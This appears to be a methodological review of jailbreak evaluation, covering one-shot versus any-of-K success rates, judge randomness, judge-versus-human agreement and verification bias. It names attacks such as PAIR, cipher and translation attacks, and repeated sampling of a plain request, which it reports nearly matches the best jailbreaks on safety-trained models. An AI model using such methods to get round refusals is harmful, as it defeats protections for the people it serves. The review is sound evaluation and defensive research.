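For the rerun, Chouldechova and colleagues used the same 100 requests and the same 49 settings, but sampled 49 answers per request under each setting, or about 240,000 answers per model. They also added two temperatures higher than any in the original study. With 49 answers per request, they could compute both a one-shot ASR and an any-of-49 ASR for every setting.

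On Llama 2 13B Chat, the one-shot ASR stayed near 0.2 under almost every setting and changed noticeably only at the highest temperatures, while the any-of-49 ASR climbed steadily with temperature. This partly contradicts the 2023 study, which concluded that some decoding settings make the model more vulnerable on a given try. Results for the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat fit that conclusion better, since its one-shot ASR rose more clearly with temperature.

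At low temperatures, most requests either nearly always succeed or nearly never do. Raising the temperature lowers the chance of success for many requests that used to succeed and lifts it slightly above zero for others. These changes roughly cancel in the average success rate, but not in the share of requests that succeed at least once in 49 attempts.

In a hypothetical set of 100 requests sampled at a low temperature, 20 always succeed and 80 never do, so the one-shot ASR and the any-of-49 ASR are both 20%. At a higher temperature, the 20 easy requests succeed 92% of the time and the other 80 succeed 2% of the time. The one-shot ASR is still 20%, but the any-of-49 ASR rises to about 70%. Most of that rise comes from the two-percentage-point change on the hard requests, which is too small to notice in a one-shot test.

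Chouldechova and colleagues assumed a perfect judge for this part of their argument to isolate the effect of the counting rule. An imperfect judge could produce the same curves. High temperatures make models ramble, and if the judge wrongly flags 2% of the rambling answers, those 80 requests move from 0% to 2% even though the model never helped with any of them. The 2023 study had already found its judge wrongly flagging answers that contained only a marker for an unknown word or the end of a text. The study filtered those answers out, but such a filter only removes errors that somebody has noticed.

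### Choosing with one model and judging with another

The 2023 study used one model to choose the answer and another to judge it, which looks like a safeguard against a judge approving its own mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues tested the effect of this separation by using the judge for both steps. This could not lower the ASR, because the judge would choose an answer it counted as a success whenever there was one. They found that the separate scorer reduced the ASR only modestly.

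The gap between the two versions measures how often the judge rejects the scorer's top-ranked answer but would have accepted another. A small gap means that the scorer and the judge mostly agree, which is unsurprising because the 2023 study trained them in the same way on different samples of the same kind of data. The small gap is therefore not evidence that the successes were real.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* gives an example of an error that the two models shared. It used the judge from the 2023 study, again with a separate scorer choosing the answer, to grade an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. On one target model, Vicuna-7B, the judge counted the attack as successful on 40 of 50 requests. The researchers read the 50 chosen answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The scorer had therefore chosen, and the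 judge had counted as successes, at least 21 answers that contained no help.

The test would be more informative if the scorer and the judge were of different kinds. Even then, a large drop in the ASR would show only that the two disagree, and determining which was wrong would require human labels.

### Plain requests as a baseline

If resampling alone can raise an ASR this far, a jailbreak given many tries should be compared with the plain request given the same number of tries. Published comparisons often lack this baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a large study of 17 jailbreaks on eight models, which gave each jailbreak about 50 tries per request but the plain requests only one. For Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in the study, the plain requests had an ASR of 0.31. The best jailbreak reached 0.88, and most of the others were below 0.6.

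Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each of the study's 160 requests at a high temperature, without applying a jailbreak. The target model was Llama 2 7B Chat according to their main text, but the 13B version according to an appendix. The any-of-50 ASR was 0.83. By this measure, asking the same question 50 times appears to work about as well as the best of the 17 jailbreaks and better than most of them.

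The 0.83 can't be set directly beside the published figures, because a different judge produced it. Chouldechova and colleagues say so, and add that they expect the two judges to largely agree. That expectation may be optimistic. They used the judge from the 2023 study, and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* shows how far its verdicts can lie from another judge's on exactly this kind of data. In its experiment with repeated requests, mentioned in the previous section, Llama 2 7B Chat answered 50 plain requests 100 times each at an ordinary temperature:

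| Judge | One answer per request | Any of 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 0% | 100% |
| Judge from the 2023 study | 0% | 80% |
| StrongREJECT's instructions, run on Qwen3-30B | 0% | 50% |

One of the researchers estimated the any-of-100 figure at about 42% from an informal reading. That experiment used different requests and a different temperature from the one that produced the 0.83, so we can't apply a correction from one to the other. But the comparison suggests that the 0.83 is too high by more than a few points. It also suggests that a good part of the effect is real, since a model that refused every request on the first try seems to have eventually given a harmful answer to nearly half of them.

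The 160 requests include the ten political requests discussed earlier, most of which don't clearly ask for anything forbidden. Some of the answers behind the 0.83 may therefore be responses to harmless requests, which would inflate both the baseline and the jailbreak figures. Comparing the two would still be useful if both used the same judge, requests and number of tries.

### Variation between runs

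In the experiments so far, the judge scored each answer once. Some judges are random, because a language model acting as a judge can sample its words just as the target model does. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) measured the effect of this randomness. They ran four jailbreaks against five open models, with two versions of Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, as judges. They counted a prompt as successful only after several harmful verdicts in a row, rather than one.

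A unanimity rule is the reverse of an any-of-K rule, because it counts a case as harmful only if every verdict is harmful. If the judge flags a borderline case 80% of the time, at least one of ten verdicts will almost certainly be harmful, but all ten will be harmful only about 11% of the time. Requiring ten unanimous verdicts instead of one lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge that Monteuuis and colleagues tested. The ASR of PAIR, an attack in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt, fell from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the attacks by ASR did not change.

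When Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to zero, the drop disappeared, so the judge's randomness had caused all of it. Raising the temperature from zero to one cut the attack success rate (ASR) by 15 to 54 points, with the largest fall under the ten-verdict rule. (The paper's list of contributions describes the 54 points as an inflation of the single-verdict ASR, which doesn't match its results.) Two studies that use the same judge at different temperatures are in effect using different judges, and Monteuuis and colleagues note that papers rarely report this setting.

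Their data can't support their further claim that a prompt that passes all ten evaluations is genuinely harmful. Requiring unanimous verdicts, like taking a majority vote, removes the judge's chance errors but not its systematic ones.

The same study shows regression to the mean in the search for a jailbreak. When the search stopped at the first harmful verdict, many of the prompts it kept failed when judged again. When it continued until a prompt had passed ten times in a row, the ASR under the ten-verdict rule was 12 to 30 points higher, and most of the prompts kept passing. Monteuuis and colleagues interpret this as a better attack. The longer search also selects more strictly on the judge's verdicts, so it would favour prompts that reliably mislead the judge just as much as prompts that reliably produce harmful responses.

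Changing the random seed, which fixes the sequence of random choices in a run, moved most results by no more than 20 points. One result varied by 50 points, but that test used only ten prompts, so each changed outcome moved the result by ten points.

Setting the target model's temperature to zero doesn't remove all variation either. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts to two Claude models ten times each at zero temperature. The exact-match rate was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Chouldechova and colleagues also saw occasional differences on their own hardware, under a setting that should have given identical answers every time. A one-shot ASR from a single run can therefore change when the run is repeated.

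### Variation between attack settings

Most attacks have adjustable settings, such as the number of rounds or the style of the prompt. Researchers often try several and report the best result, which is itself a selection effect. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) proposes reporting the mean success rate over all the settings tested, the rate for the best single setting, and union coverage, which is the share of requests for which at least one setting succeeded.

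They computed all three for PAIR and for an attack that teaches the target model a cipher and then makes harmful requests in that cipher. Each test used 100 requests, with the HarmBench classifier as judge.

| Attack | Target model | Settings | Mean ASR | Best setting | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Mistral-7B | 9 | 40% | 69% | 88% |
| PAIR | Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 52% | 75% | 93% |
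| Cipher | Mistral-7B | 36 | 16% | 81% | 100% |
| Cipher | Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 7% | 52% | 85% |
| Cipher | Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 3% | 17% | 43% |

A reader who saw only the 81% result from the best setting for Mistral-7B would think the cipher attack was about five times as effective as it was on average across settings.

Maple and colleagues conclude from the union coverage that different settings break different requests, so a defender who studies only the best setting will underestimate the danger. But union coverage is an any-of-K rate, with K equal to 9 or 36, so it would exceed the best setting's rate even if all the settings were equivalent, as long as the answers varied from run to run. The study lacks a control that repeats the best setting 9 or 36 times. For this reason, the rerun by Chouldechova and colleagues samples repeatedly within each setting.

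The cipher results give some indication of what that control might show. In six of the 36 settings, the cipher changes no letters, so the request arrives in more or less plain language. On Mistral-7B, those six settings alone succeeded on 95% of the requests. Most of the attack's success on that model seems to have come from a few tries without a working cipher, which is another reason to use the plain request as a baseline.

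False positives could also build up across the 36 settings, as they do across repeated samples, but the data give some evidence against a constant error rate. On both Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.1-8B, 24 of the 36 settings produced no flags in 2,400 answers, where a constant 1% error rate would have produced about 24 flags. The judge may still make more errors on answers that look like compliance, which are presumably rare when the cipher has confused the model. Nobody labelled the flagged answers, so we don't know how much of the 43% on Llama-3.1-8B is real.

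### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

The number of attempts can change which attack looks best as well as how good it looks. On Vicuna-7B, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* compared an attack that wraps the request in fiction with one that repeatedly rephrases it. When the fictional attack got one answer and the rephrasing attack got up to 25, rephrasing led 64% to 32%. When each got at most five, the fictional attack led 66% to 16%. The second comparison also gave the rephrasing attack fewer starting points, which may explain part of the reversal.

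A ranking at one budget therefore says little about the ranking at another, and measuring ASR at a large budget is expensive. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer a way to predict it, called SABER. They assume that each request has its own fixed chance of success per attempt, and that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They estimate the curve from 100 attempts per request and then extrapolate to N attempts with

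predicted ASR at N = 1 − (1 − ASR at 100) × (100 / N)^a

The exponent a comes from the fitted curve and depends on how many requests have a very small chance of success. If 80% of requests have succeeded at least once after 100 attempts and a is 0.4, the formula predicts 92% after 1,000.

The share of unbroken requests falls as a power of N here, although the chance that any single request stays unbroken falls much faster. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains why. Easy requests break early, so the remaining requests are increasingly ones with a tiny chance of breaking on each attempt, and overall progress slows. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, had already used the same family of curves for such forecasts and proposed using more of the samples on harder problems.

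Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 requests, using all 12 combinations of three attacks, two target models and two judges. Its predictions for 1,000 attempts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average (the paper's introduction says 1.25, but the results table gives 1.66), and the largest error was about 6 points. A simpler method, which uses each request's observed success rate as the prediction, was off by 12.04 points on average. It predicted too low a rate in 11 of the 12 cases because it assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed.

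These forecasts predict the judge's verdicts well. The "ground truth" in the test is the judge's verdict on 1,000 attempts, and SABER treats the attacker, the target model and the judge as a single process that either yields a flag or doesn't. For one attack on Llama-3.1-8B, the ground truth was 97.55% with the HarmBench classifier and 87.99% with the other judge. SABER predicted both to within about a percentage point, but the gap between the judges was more than five times its average error.

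The method extrapolates judge errors along with real successes, and the errors may grow faster than the successes. Suppose the target model never helps with a certain group of requests, and the judge wrongly flags 0.2% of its answers to them. About 18% of these requests would count as broken after 100 attempts, and about 86% after 1,000. Even a perfectly accurate forecast of this growth would predict only judge errors. The exponent is also most sensitive to requests that the judge flags very rarely, where a flag is most likely to be false.

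Researchers still disagree about the shape of the curve relating attack success to the number of attempts. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a power law under weak attacks and a faster, exponential approach to 100% under strong ones. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, finds that the exponent drifts as the number of attempts grows, and extrapolates from 100 attempts to 10,000 with a different statistical model that holds up under two automated judges. A low, constant rate of false positives would also bend the curve, because the judge would eventually flag an answer to every request. More samples can show which curve fits the judge's flags best, but someone would have to read the answers first flagged after hundreds of failures to find out whether the curve describes the target model or the judge.

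## Judges compared with human labels on broad samples of answers

In the studies below, people labelled a broad mix of answers, including many that a judge had passed as harmless, so the labels can be used to measure a judge's recall and false positive rate as well as its precision. The best judges agree with the human labels on more than 95% of answers, but the same judge can agree far less often in another study, sometimes on the same answers.

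### The 2024 validations and the "empty jailbreak"

To validate the HarmBench classifier, Mazeika and colleagues collected human labels for about 600 answers from many models and attacks. The classifier matched 93.2% of these labels. GPT-4 with another paper's instructions matched 88.4%, a check for refusal phrases matched 69.9%, and the safety classifier Llama Guard matched 66.9%.

The 93.2% probably makes the classifier look better than it is. The developers tuned GPT-4's instructions on these same answers, trained the classifier to copy GPT-4, and tracked its accuracy on the set as it rose over 15 rounds of training. The human labellers also used the criteria in the classifier's prompt, which put judges built around other definitions at a disadvantage.

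Mazeika and colleagues also checked their second classifier, which they offer for tuning attacks. It made 51 errors on the set and the main classifier made 41, with 26 in common. They concluded that the two are distinct enough to keep tuning and grading separate. But we'd expect only three or four shared errors if the errors were unrelated. With 26 shared, an attack tuned to fool the second classifier would probably often fool the main one too.

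Souly and colleagues tested nine judges, including two versions of StrongREJECT, on their 1,361 labelled answers, which came from 60 requests and 17 jailbreaks. Few of the jailbreaks worked on the three ordinary target models, so the researchers added Dolphin, the model without safety training, to get more harmful answers. Even so, their published averages imply that people gave about three quarters of the answers a score of zero.

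On a scale from 0 to 1, StrongREJECT scored answers 0.012 too high on average, with a mean absolute error of 0.077. The HarmBench classifier did nearly as well, with a bias of 0.013 and an error of 0.090. I give that result more weight than the 93.2% reported by the classifier's developers, because a different team tested the classifier on answers it hadn't been tuned on.

Older judges did much worse. A judge that checks for refusal phrases overscored answers by 0.48 on average, and the judge from the PAIR attack overscored them by 0.15. Many of the successes they counted were what Souly and colleagues call empty jailbreaks, in which the model stops refusing but gives the attacker little of use. For example, a GPT-4 judge from earlier work gave the maximum score to an answer in which the model agreed to help but only broke the question into fragments.

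Checking for refusal phrases also ranked the jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 Turbo somewhat backwards, with a rank correlation of −0.39. This fits the tests in which the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals tended to produce worse answers.

When most answers are harmless, a judge can have a low average error even if it scores harmful answers badly. OpenAI's moderation tool had an overall error of 0.197, slightly lower than the PAIR judge's 0.205. Its overall error was low because it scored most answers at zero, but its error was 0.76 on the answers that people considered at least partly harmful.

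### Success rates from 3% to 53% on the same answers

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested four judges on 596 of the answers in the HarmBench validation set. One was the HarmBench classifier, and the other three were small general-purpose models prompted to reply "Yes" or "No". Human labelers had marked about 270 of the answers harmful, so a judge that matched their labels exactly would report an attack success rate (ASR) of 45%. The last column shows the ASR implied by each judge's precision and recall.

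| Judge | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | ASR it would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 0.901 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, prompted | 0.810 | 0.648 | 0.772 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 0.940 | 0.174 | 0.621 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 0.889 | 0.059 | 0.571 | 3% |

The classifier rarely misses a harmful answer but flags too many harmless ones. The prompted judges are usually right when they flag an answer, but they miss between a third and nearly all of the harmful answers. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy is barely above the 55% that a judge would get by calling every answer harmless.

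These results are weak evidence about prompted judges in general. Gao wrote one set of instructions and didn't tune it, ran compressed versions of the models, and took the first word of each reply as the verdict, which left no room for reasoning. In the 2024 validation, GPT-4 had agreed with human labels on 88% of essentially the same answers, so prompting alone doesn't cause low recall.

The wording of the instructions probably isn't the whole explanation either. Huang and colleagues, who built JailMeter, ran it on Qwen2.5-7B with different instructions and answers from Gao's. Precision was 100% and recall was 7%, the same pattern Gao found with this model. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 5,477 examples labelled by JailMeter running on GPT-4o-mini, and recall on the test answers rose to 90%. Small models can apparently do this job but seem to need training for it.

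The HarmBench classifier also did worse here than in its own validation, making 59 errors compared with the 41 that Mazeika and colleagues counted. Compression explains at most about eight of the extra errors, because Gao's compressed version classified 98.7% of answers the same way as the original. The rest may come from small differences in the labels.

Gao's figures imply that the classifier flagged 16% of the harmless answers. If 10% of the answers were harmful instead of 45%, the same error rates would lower its precision from 84% to about 40%.

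### Six judges on two datasets

Mu compared six judges on two datasets that other teams had labelled. Chu and colleagues, who developed JADES, built the first, JailbreakQR. They ran five attacks on four target models using 260 requests, sampled 400 of the 4,160 answers at random, and had three people label each sampled answer as failed, partially successful or successful. Mu counted both partially successful and successful answers as harmful.

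The second dataset, JailMeter-Eva, comes from Huang and colleagues. They sent 60 requests, altered by 11 jailbreaks, to GPT-4o mini and dropped every answer that contained a refusal phrase. They then labelled 330 of the remaining answers, and 73 of those counted as harmful.

Mu ran five of the six judges on the same underlying model, a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen without the usual refusals. The sixth, the HarmBench classifier, is itself a model, so Mu used it as released. On JailbreakQR, JADES came first with 92.3% accuracy, an F1 of 92.5% and a false positive rate of 5.8%. StrongREJECT had 89.5% accuracy and an F1 of 89.8%, and the HarmBench classifier had 88.3% accuracy and an F1 of 88.5%. JailbreakBench's judge had the lowest F1, at 81.2%.

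JADES also came first on JailMeter-Eva, followed by StrongREJECT and the HarmBench classifier. The table shows some of Mu's results on that dataset alongside those of Huang and colleagues. I calculated some entries from the percentages in the two papers. The true ASR is 22%.

| Judge | Tested by | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate | ASR it would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
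| JADES | Mu | 95.2% | 87% | 92% | 89% | 4% | 23% |
| StrongREJECT | Mu | 93.0% | 81% | 89% | 85% | 6% | 24% |
| JailbreakBench | Mu | 85.5% | 65% | 75% | 70% | 12% | 26% |
| JailMeter | Huang and colleagues | 97.3% | 93% | 95% | 94% | 2% | 22% |
| HarmBench classifier | Huang and colleagues | 80.3% | 53% | 85% | 66% | 21% | 35% |
| StrongREJECT | Huang and colleagues | 80.9% | 69% | 26% | 38% | 3% | 8% |
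| Llama Guard | Huang and colleagues | 77.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| JailbreakRadar | Huang and colleagues | 29.1% | 24% | 99% | 38% | 91% | 92% |

JailbreakBench's judge classified 85.5% of the answers correctly, but more than a third of its flags were wrong. It flagged 55 of the 73 harmful answers and 30 of the 257 harmless ones, so only 55 of its 85 flags were correct, a precision of 64.7%. Its accuracy was higher than its precision because most of the answers were harmless and it left most of those unflagged. With so many harmless answers in the sample, Llama Guard was 77.9% accurate without flagging any.

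The judge's ASR of 26% is also close to the true 22%, because the 18 harmful answers it missed offset most of the 30 harmless ones it wrongly flagged. That may be good enough for someone who only wants an average. But if someone uses the flags to select answers for a training set or for publication, the errors don't cancel, and 35% of the selected answers would be harmless.

### What leaving out refusals does

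Plain refusals are easy to judge, so including them makes a judge look better. If we added 330 refusals to JailMeter-Eva and JailbreakBench's judge classified them all correctly, its accuracy would rise from 85.5% to 92.7% and its false positive rate would fall from 11.7% to 5.1%, even though it made the same mistakes. Its precision and recall would not change.

If researchers measure a judge's false positive rate on a set with many refusals and then apply that rate to an attack that the target model rarely refuses, they will underestimate how many of the judge's flags are false.

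Filtering by phrase also removes difficult answers that apologize and then comply, so JailMeter-Eva can't be used to measure how judges handle them. Mazeika and colleagues built a test set of such answers. Their classifier labeled 96% of them correctly, compared with 51% for Llama Guard and 45% for matching refusal phrases. Gao tested a related weakness by adding refusals to harmful answers, and found that prompted judges were easily misled.

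### StrongREJECT as too lenient and too strict

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about StrongREJECT. Chu and colleagues tested its small fine-tuned version on JailbreakQR, measured 100% recall and 83% precision, and concluded that it gives too much credit for willingness. Huang and colleagues ran its written instructions on GPT-4o-mini, measured 26% recall on JailMeter-Eva, and concluded that its criteria are so abstract that the judge becomes overly cautious. Mu used the same instructions on the same answers and measured 89% recall.

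The two studies on JailMeter-Eva used different underlying models for their judges. Mu used a Qwen model that seldom refuses to judge, at temperature 1, while Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0. The StrongREJECT figures from Huang and colleagues are more consistent with a total of 314 answers than 330, so the judge may have failed to return a usable score for some answers.

I doubt the model explains everything, because Souly and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini and found almost no bias. The threshold may also matter. Mu used StrongREJECT's released threshold, while Huang and colleagues describe the standard as requiring an answer to be both convincing and specific, which sounds stricter than a low cut-off on the average of the two ratings.

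The results for the HarmBench classifier are harder to reconcile, because it doesn't use a separate underlying model. In the test by Huang and colleagues, it had an F1 of 66%, compared with 70% for JailbreakBench's judge, but Mu ranked it clearly above that judge. The two studies may have formatted or shortened the answers differently before passing them to the classifier.

Mu's results on JailbreakQR don't match the label counts that Chu and colleagues report for the dataset. They list 138 partial and 117 full successes, or 255 harmful answers under the mapping Mu describes. Mu's percentages for JADES imply about 211, and the figures for StrongREJECT and the HarmBench classifier also rule out 255. The gap of 44 answers is 11% of the dataset, while only four percentage points separate first place from third. Until someone explains the gap, I wouldn't put much weight on the order of the top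 three.

### Home advantage

Each dataset in Mu's comparison came from a team that also built one of the judges, and that judge scored highest in the team's own tests. Chu and colleagues report that JADES had 98.5% agreement with human labels on JailbreakQR, while every other judge was below 89%. Huang and colleagues report 97.3% agreement for JailMeter on JailMeter-Eva. In Mu's comparison, JADES had only 92.3% agreement on JailbreakQR, and JailMeter scored below both StrongREJECT and the HarmBench classifier on JailMeter-Eva.

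This can happen without anyone cheating, because a team that writes both the judge's instructions and the labelling guide will tend to resolve borderline cases the same way in both. Huang and colleagues also used 200 answers from JailMeter-Eva to compare settings for one of JailMeter's parameters, although the choice made little difference.

The best evidence for JADES is therefore its 95.2% on JailMeter-Eva, because a rival team chose the answers and wrote the labelling rule. JailMeter has no comparably strong result on a dataset built by another team.

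### Stronger models are not always better judges

Using a better underlying model doesn't always make a judge more reliable. Huang and colleagues ran three judges on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. A prompted version of the HarmBench judge improved steadily, but StrongREJECT's precision and recall both fell to zero on GPT-5.1, which means that it didn't correctly flag a single harmful answer.

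Huang and colleagues suggest that a stronger model applies a strict standard more strictly. The model may instead have refused to judge answers, and the researchers' code may have counted its refusals as "harmless". Chu and colleagues saw such refusals when they ran most of JADES's steps on GPT-4.1, which sometimes wouldn't copy out the relevant sentences from a harmful answer. GPT-4.1's yes-or-no verdicts matched GPT-4o's only 61% of the time, compared with 97% for GPT-4o-mini and 93% for DeepSeek-V3.

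JailMeter was less accurate with GPT-4o (91.2%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (92.0%) than with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini (97.3%). It missed a quarter of the harmful answers when it used Gemini, while nearly a quarter of the answers it flagged with GPT-4o were not harmful. Researchers who upgrade the model behind a judge therefore need to check the judge against human labels again.

### How much depends on the definition of success

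Some disagreement between judges and human labellers arises because they use different criteria. *GuidedBench* reviewed 37 jailbreak studies published since 2022 and found that their evaluations lacked criteria specific to each request. Without such criteria, judges and labellers must each decide what a sufficient answer would contain, and they may decide differently.

JailbreakQR illustrates how much this can matter, because its human labels distinguish partial from full success. JADES flagged 253 of the 400 answers, and people had labeled 251 of those at least partially successful, so its precision was 99%. If only full successes counted, which is close to the rule Huang and colleagues used for JailMeter-Eva, the precision of the same flags would be at most 46%, because people labeled only 117 of the 400 answers full successes.

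JADES is less reliable when a user raises the threshold to count only full successes. When it used all three labels, it matched the human labels on 86.3% of answers. It identified 69 of the 117 full successes and labeled the other 48 as partial.

That strictness probably lowered the earlier figures for the attacks Chu and colleagues rescored, where full successes made up at most a quarter of successes. On JailbreakQR, that share would be 28% under JADES's scoring but is 46% under the human labels. If JADES understated the share by a similar proportion for the rescored attacks, full successes are still a minority there.

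### Human disagreement and the best possible score

People don't fully agree with each other either, which limits what a comparison with their labels can establish. The Krippendorff's alpha of 0.823 for JailbreakQR counts neighbouring labels, such as "failed" and "partially successful", as partial agreement. If all the disagreements were of that kind, two labellers would have chosen the same label about 77% of the time, by my rough calculation.

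For JailMeter-Eva, Huang and colleagues had three people independently label a random 100 of the 330 answers. Their Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters after correcting for chance, was 0.86. If harmful answers were as common in that sample as in the full set, two labellers would have agreed about 95% of the time.

A judge can agree with the majority label more often than two individual labellers agree with each other, because a majority vote removes some individual mistakes. How many it removes depends on where the mistakes fall. Suppose that two labellers disagree on 10% of answers:

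- If the disagreements are random slips, each labeller is wrong about 5% of the time and the majority of three is wrong less than 1% of the time. A perfect judge could reach 99% agreement.
- If the disagreements all fall on 20% of answers that are so ambiguous that each label is a coin toss, the majority label is a coin toss there too. Even an ideal judge would match it on only half of those answers, for a total of 90%.

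Real labels presumably fall somewhere in between. We can't tell where from alpha, because both cases can produce the same value. JADES's 98.5% on JailbreakQR would be close to the limit in the first case, but implausibly high in the second unless the judge had learned these particular labellers' habits. We could find out by having a second group label the same answers and checking how often the two groups' majority labels agree.

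Label errors are a bigger problem when few answers are harmful. In its developers' test, JailMeter flagged 74 answers in JailMeter-Eva, and five of those flags counted as false positives. If the labellers had mistakenly marked five harmful answers as harmless, a judge that made no mistakes could have had the same five false positives.

Small samples add to the uncertainty. With only 73 harmful answers, the 95% margin of error on JailbreakBench's 75% recall is about plus or minus ten percentage points. In Mu's test on this dataset, JADES made 16 errors and StrongREJECT made 23, a difference that could easily be due to chance or a few debatable labels. The difference between either of them and a judge that flags 92% of the answers is far too large to explain that way.

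## Judges compared with human labels on answers a judge had already flagged

Judges look much worse when people label only the answers another judge has already called harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports 6,642 human labels collected this way and concludes that judges do about as well as guessing. The HarmBench classifier agreed with people on 90% of the broad sample that Gao used, but on only 59% of a balanced subset of these flagged answers. The attacks in the newer study may produce answers that are harder to judge, but how the researchers picked the answers could also have lowered the figure, even for a good judge.

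### How the researchers chose the answers

The researchers took 100 requests from HarmBench and ran five attack methods on four target models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-32B and two sizes of Google's Gemma 3. The fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT scored the answers from 0 to 1, and people labelled only those that scored above 0.5. They used a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (harmful), with 3 or more counting as harmful. An answer that only partly complied could score 3, and the labellers ignored accuracy, so instructions that wouldn't work could still count as harmful.

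Labellers had to pass a ten-example quiz before labelling 4,272 of the answers. The researchers reviewed 90 of these labelling assignments and found 95% agreement on whether the answer was harmful.

People labelled only the flagged answers because of cost. Most jailbreak attempts fail, and one of the attacks, Best-of-N, tries each request up to 10,000 times. Nearly all the unflagged answers would be refusals, heavily hedged replies or irrelevant text. Labelling them would have used up the budget and revealed few disagreements between people and the judge.

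A small random sample of unflagged answers wouldn't have ruled out a large number of missed harmful ones. With 100 requests, Best-of-N can produce up to a million answers from a single target model. If people read 300 of the unflagged answers and found nothing harmful, the share of harmful answers among all the unflagged ones could still be as high as 1%. That would be about 10,000 missed answers, more than the study labelled in total.

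### How many of the flagged answers were harmful

The paper's figures for StrongREJECT's precision are inconsistent. It lists 1,437 harmful answers (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%). But 1,437 is 22% of the total of 6,642, so either the counts or the percentages are swapped, and the precision is either 22% or 78%. The ICML 2026 abstract repeats the total but doesn't give the split.

The lower figure is very likely correct, because the paper also reports that the number of answers falls as the rating rises from 1 to 5. If it falls at every step, the three harmful ratings can't contain more than 60% of the answers, which rules out 78%. The paper's description of the split as "relatively balanced" fits neither figure, but counting the labels in the released data would give the exact precision.

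A precision of 22% is compatible with the 83% that Chu and colleagues measured for the same fine-tuned judge on JailbreakQR, where more than half of the answers were harmful. If the judge's error rates were the same in both studies, its precision would fall to 22% when fewer than one answer in ten was harmful, which is a plausible base rate for an attack that makes thousands of attempts.

### Accuracy on a balanced subset

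A judge that called every answer harmless would score 78% on the full set, so the researchers took equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers from every combination of attack and target model. This left 2,746 answers, and guessing would get half of them right.

| Judge | Accuracy on the balanced subset |
|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 59% |
| JailJudge, a judge designed for jailbreaks | 56% |
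| Llama Guard 3 | 54% |
| AegisGuard, another safety classifier | 51% |

On a sample this large, random guessing would usually score within two points of its expected score. The HarmBench classifier is therefore better than random guessing, but not by enough to be very useful.

Accuracy also depended on the combination of attack and target model. When the researchers sent plain requests with no jailbreak, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of the answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from the larger Gemma model. The researchers interpret such gaps as evidence that a judge validated on one model's answers may fail on another's. That is probably true in general, but these two figures are weak evidence for it. If the answers were spread evenly, each combination would have about 137, giving each figure a margin of error of about eight points. The researchers also chose this striking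 pair from many possible comparisons.

Changing the threshold wouldn't help much. On answers from Llama-3.1-8B, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, so its scores barely separated harmful answers from harmless ones at any threshold. Single judges' scores also had no consistent relationship with the full 1-to-5 human ratings, and averaging the scores of several judges didn't produce a clear one either.

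Labelling mistakes can explain only a small part of this. If people mislabelled 5% of harmful answers and 5% of harmless ones, about a fifth of the answers labelled harmful would actually be harmless, because harmless answers are much more common. A perfect judge would then score about 90% on the balanced subset, still far above 59%.

### What goes wrong when only flagged answers get checked

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when a test's result determines which patients get the more reliable examination used to check the test. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose result is above a threshold, so they learn little about cancer in the men below it.

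Leaving out patients who did not have the more reliable examination makes a test's recall look too high, because few of its misses are found. It also makes the false positive rate look too high. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes both effects and a study of lung scans in which 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans still had the more reliable examination. In the jailbreak study, by contrast, no answer below the threshold got a human label.

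The bias can also distort the results of a judge that had no part in the selection. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are harmful. Judge A flags 90 of the harmful answers and 90 of the harmless ones, and people label only those 180. The researchers then test judge B on the labelled answers:

| | Harmful answers | B is right on | Harmless answers | B is right on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by A | 90 | 80 | 90 | 20 |
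| Not flagged by A | 10 | 4 | 810 | 798 |

Judge B is right on 902 of the 1,000 answers, but on only 100 of the 180 that people labelled. The study would report the judge's accuracy as 56%, although it is 90% on all the answers.

| Measure for judge B | On A's flagged answers | On all 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56% | 90% |
| Recall | 89% | 84% |
| False positive rate | 78% | 9% |
| Precision | 53% | 51% |
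| AUROC of its yes-or-no verdicts | 0.56 | 0.87 |

The false positive rate changes most because A's filter removed 810 of the 900 harmless answers, and B had correctly labeled nearly all of those as harmless. Precision hardly changes because A also flagged most of the answers that B flagged.

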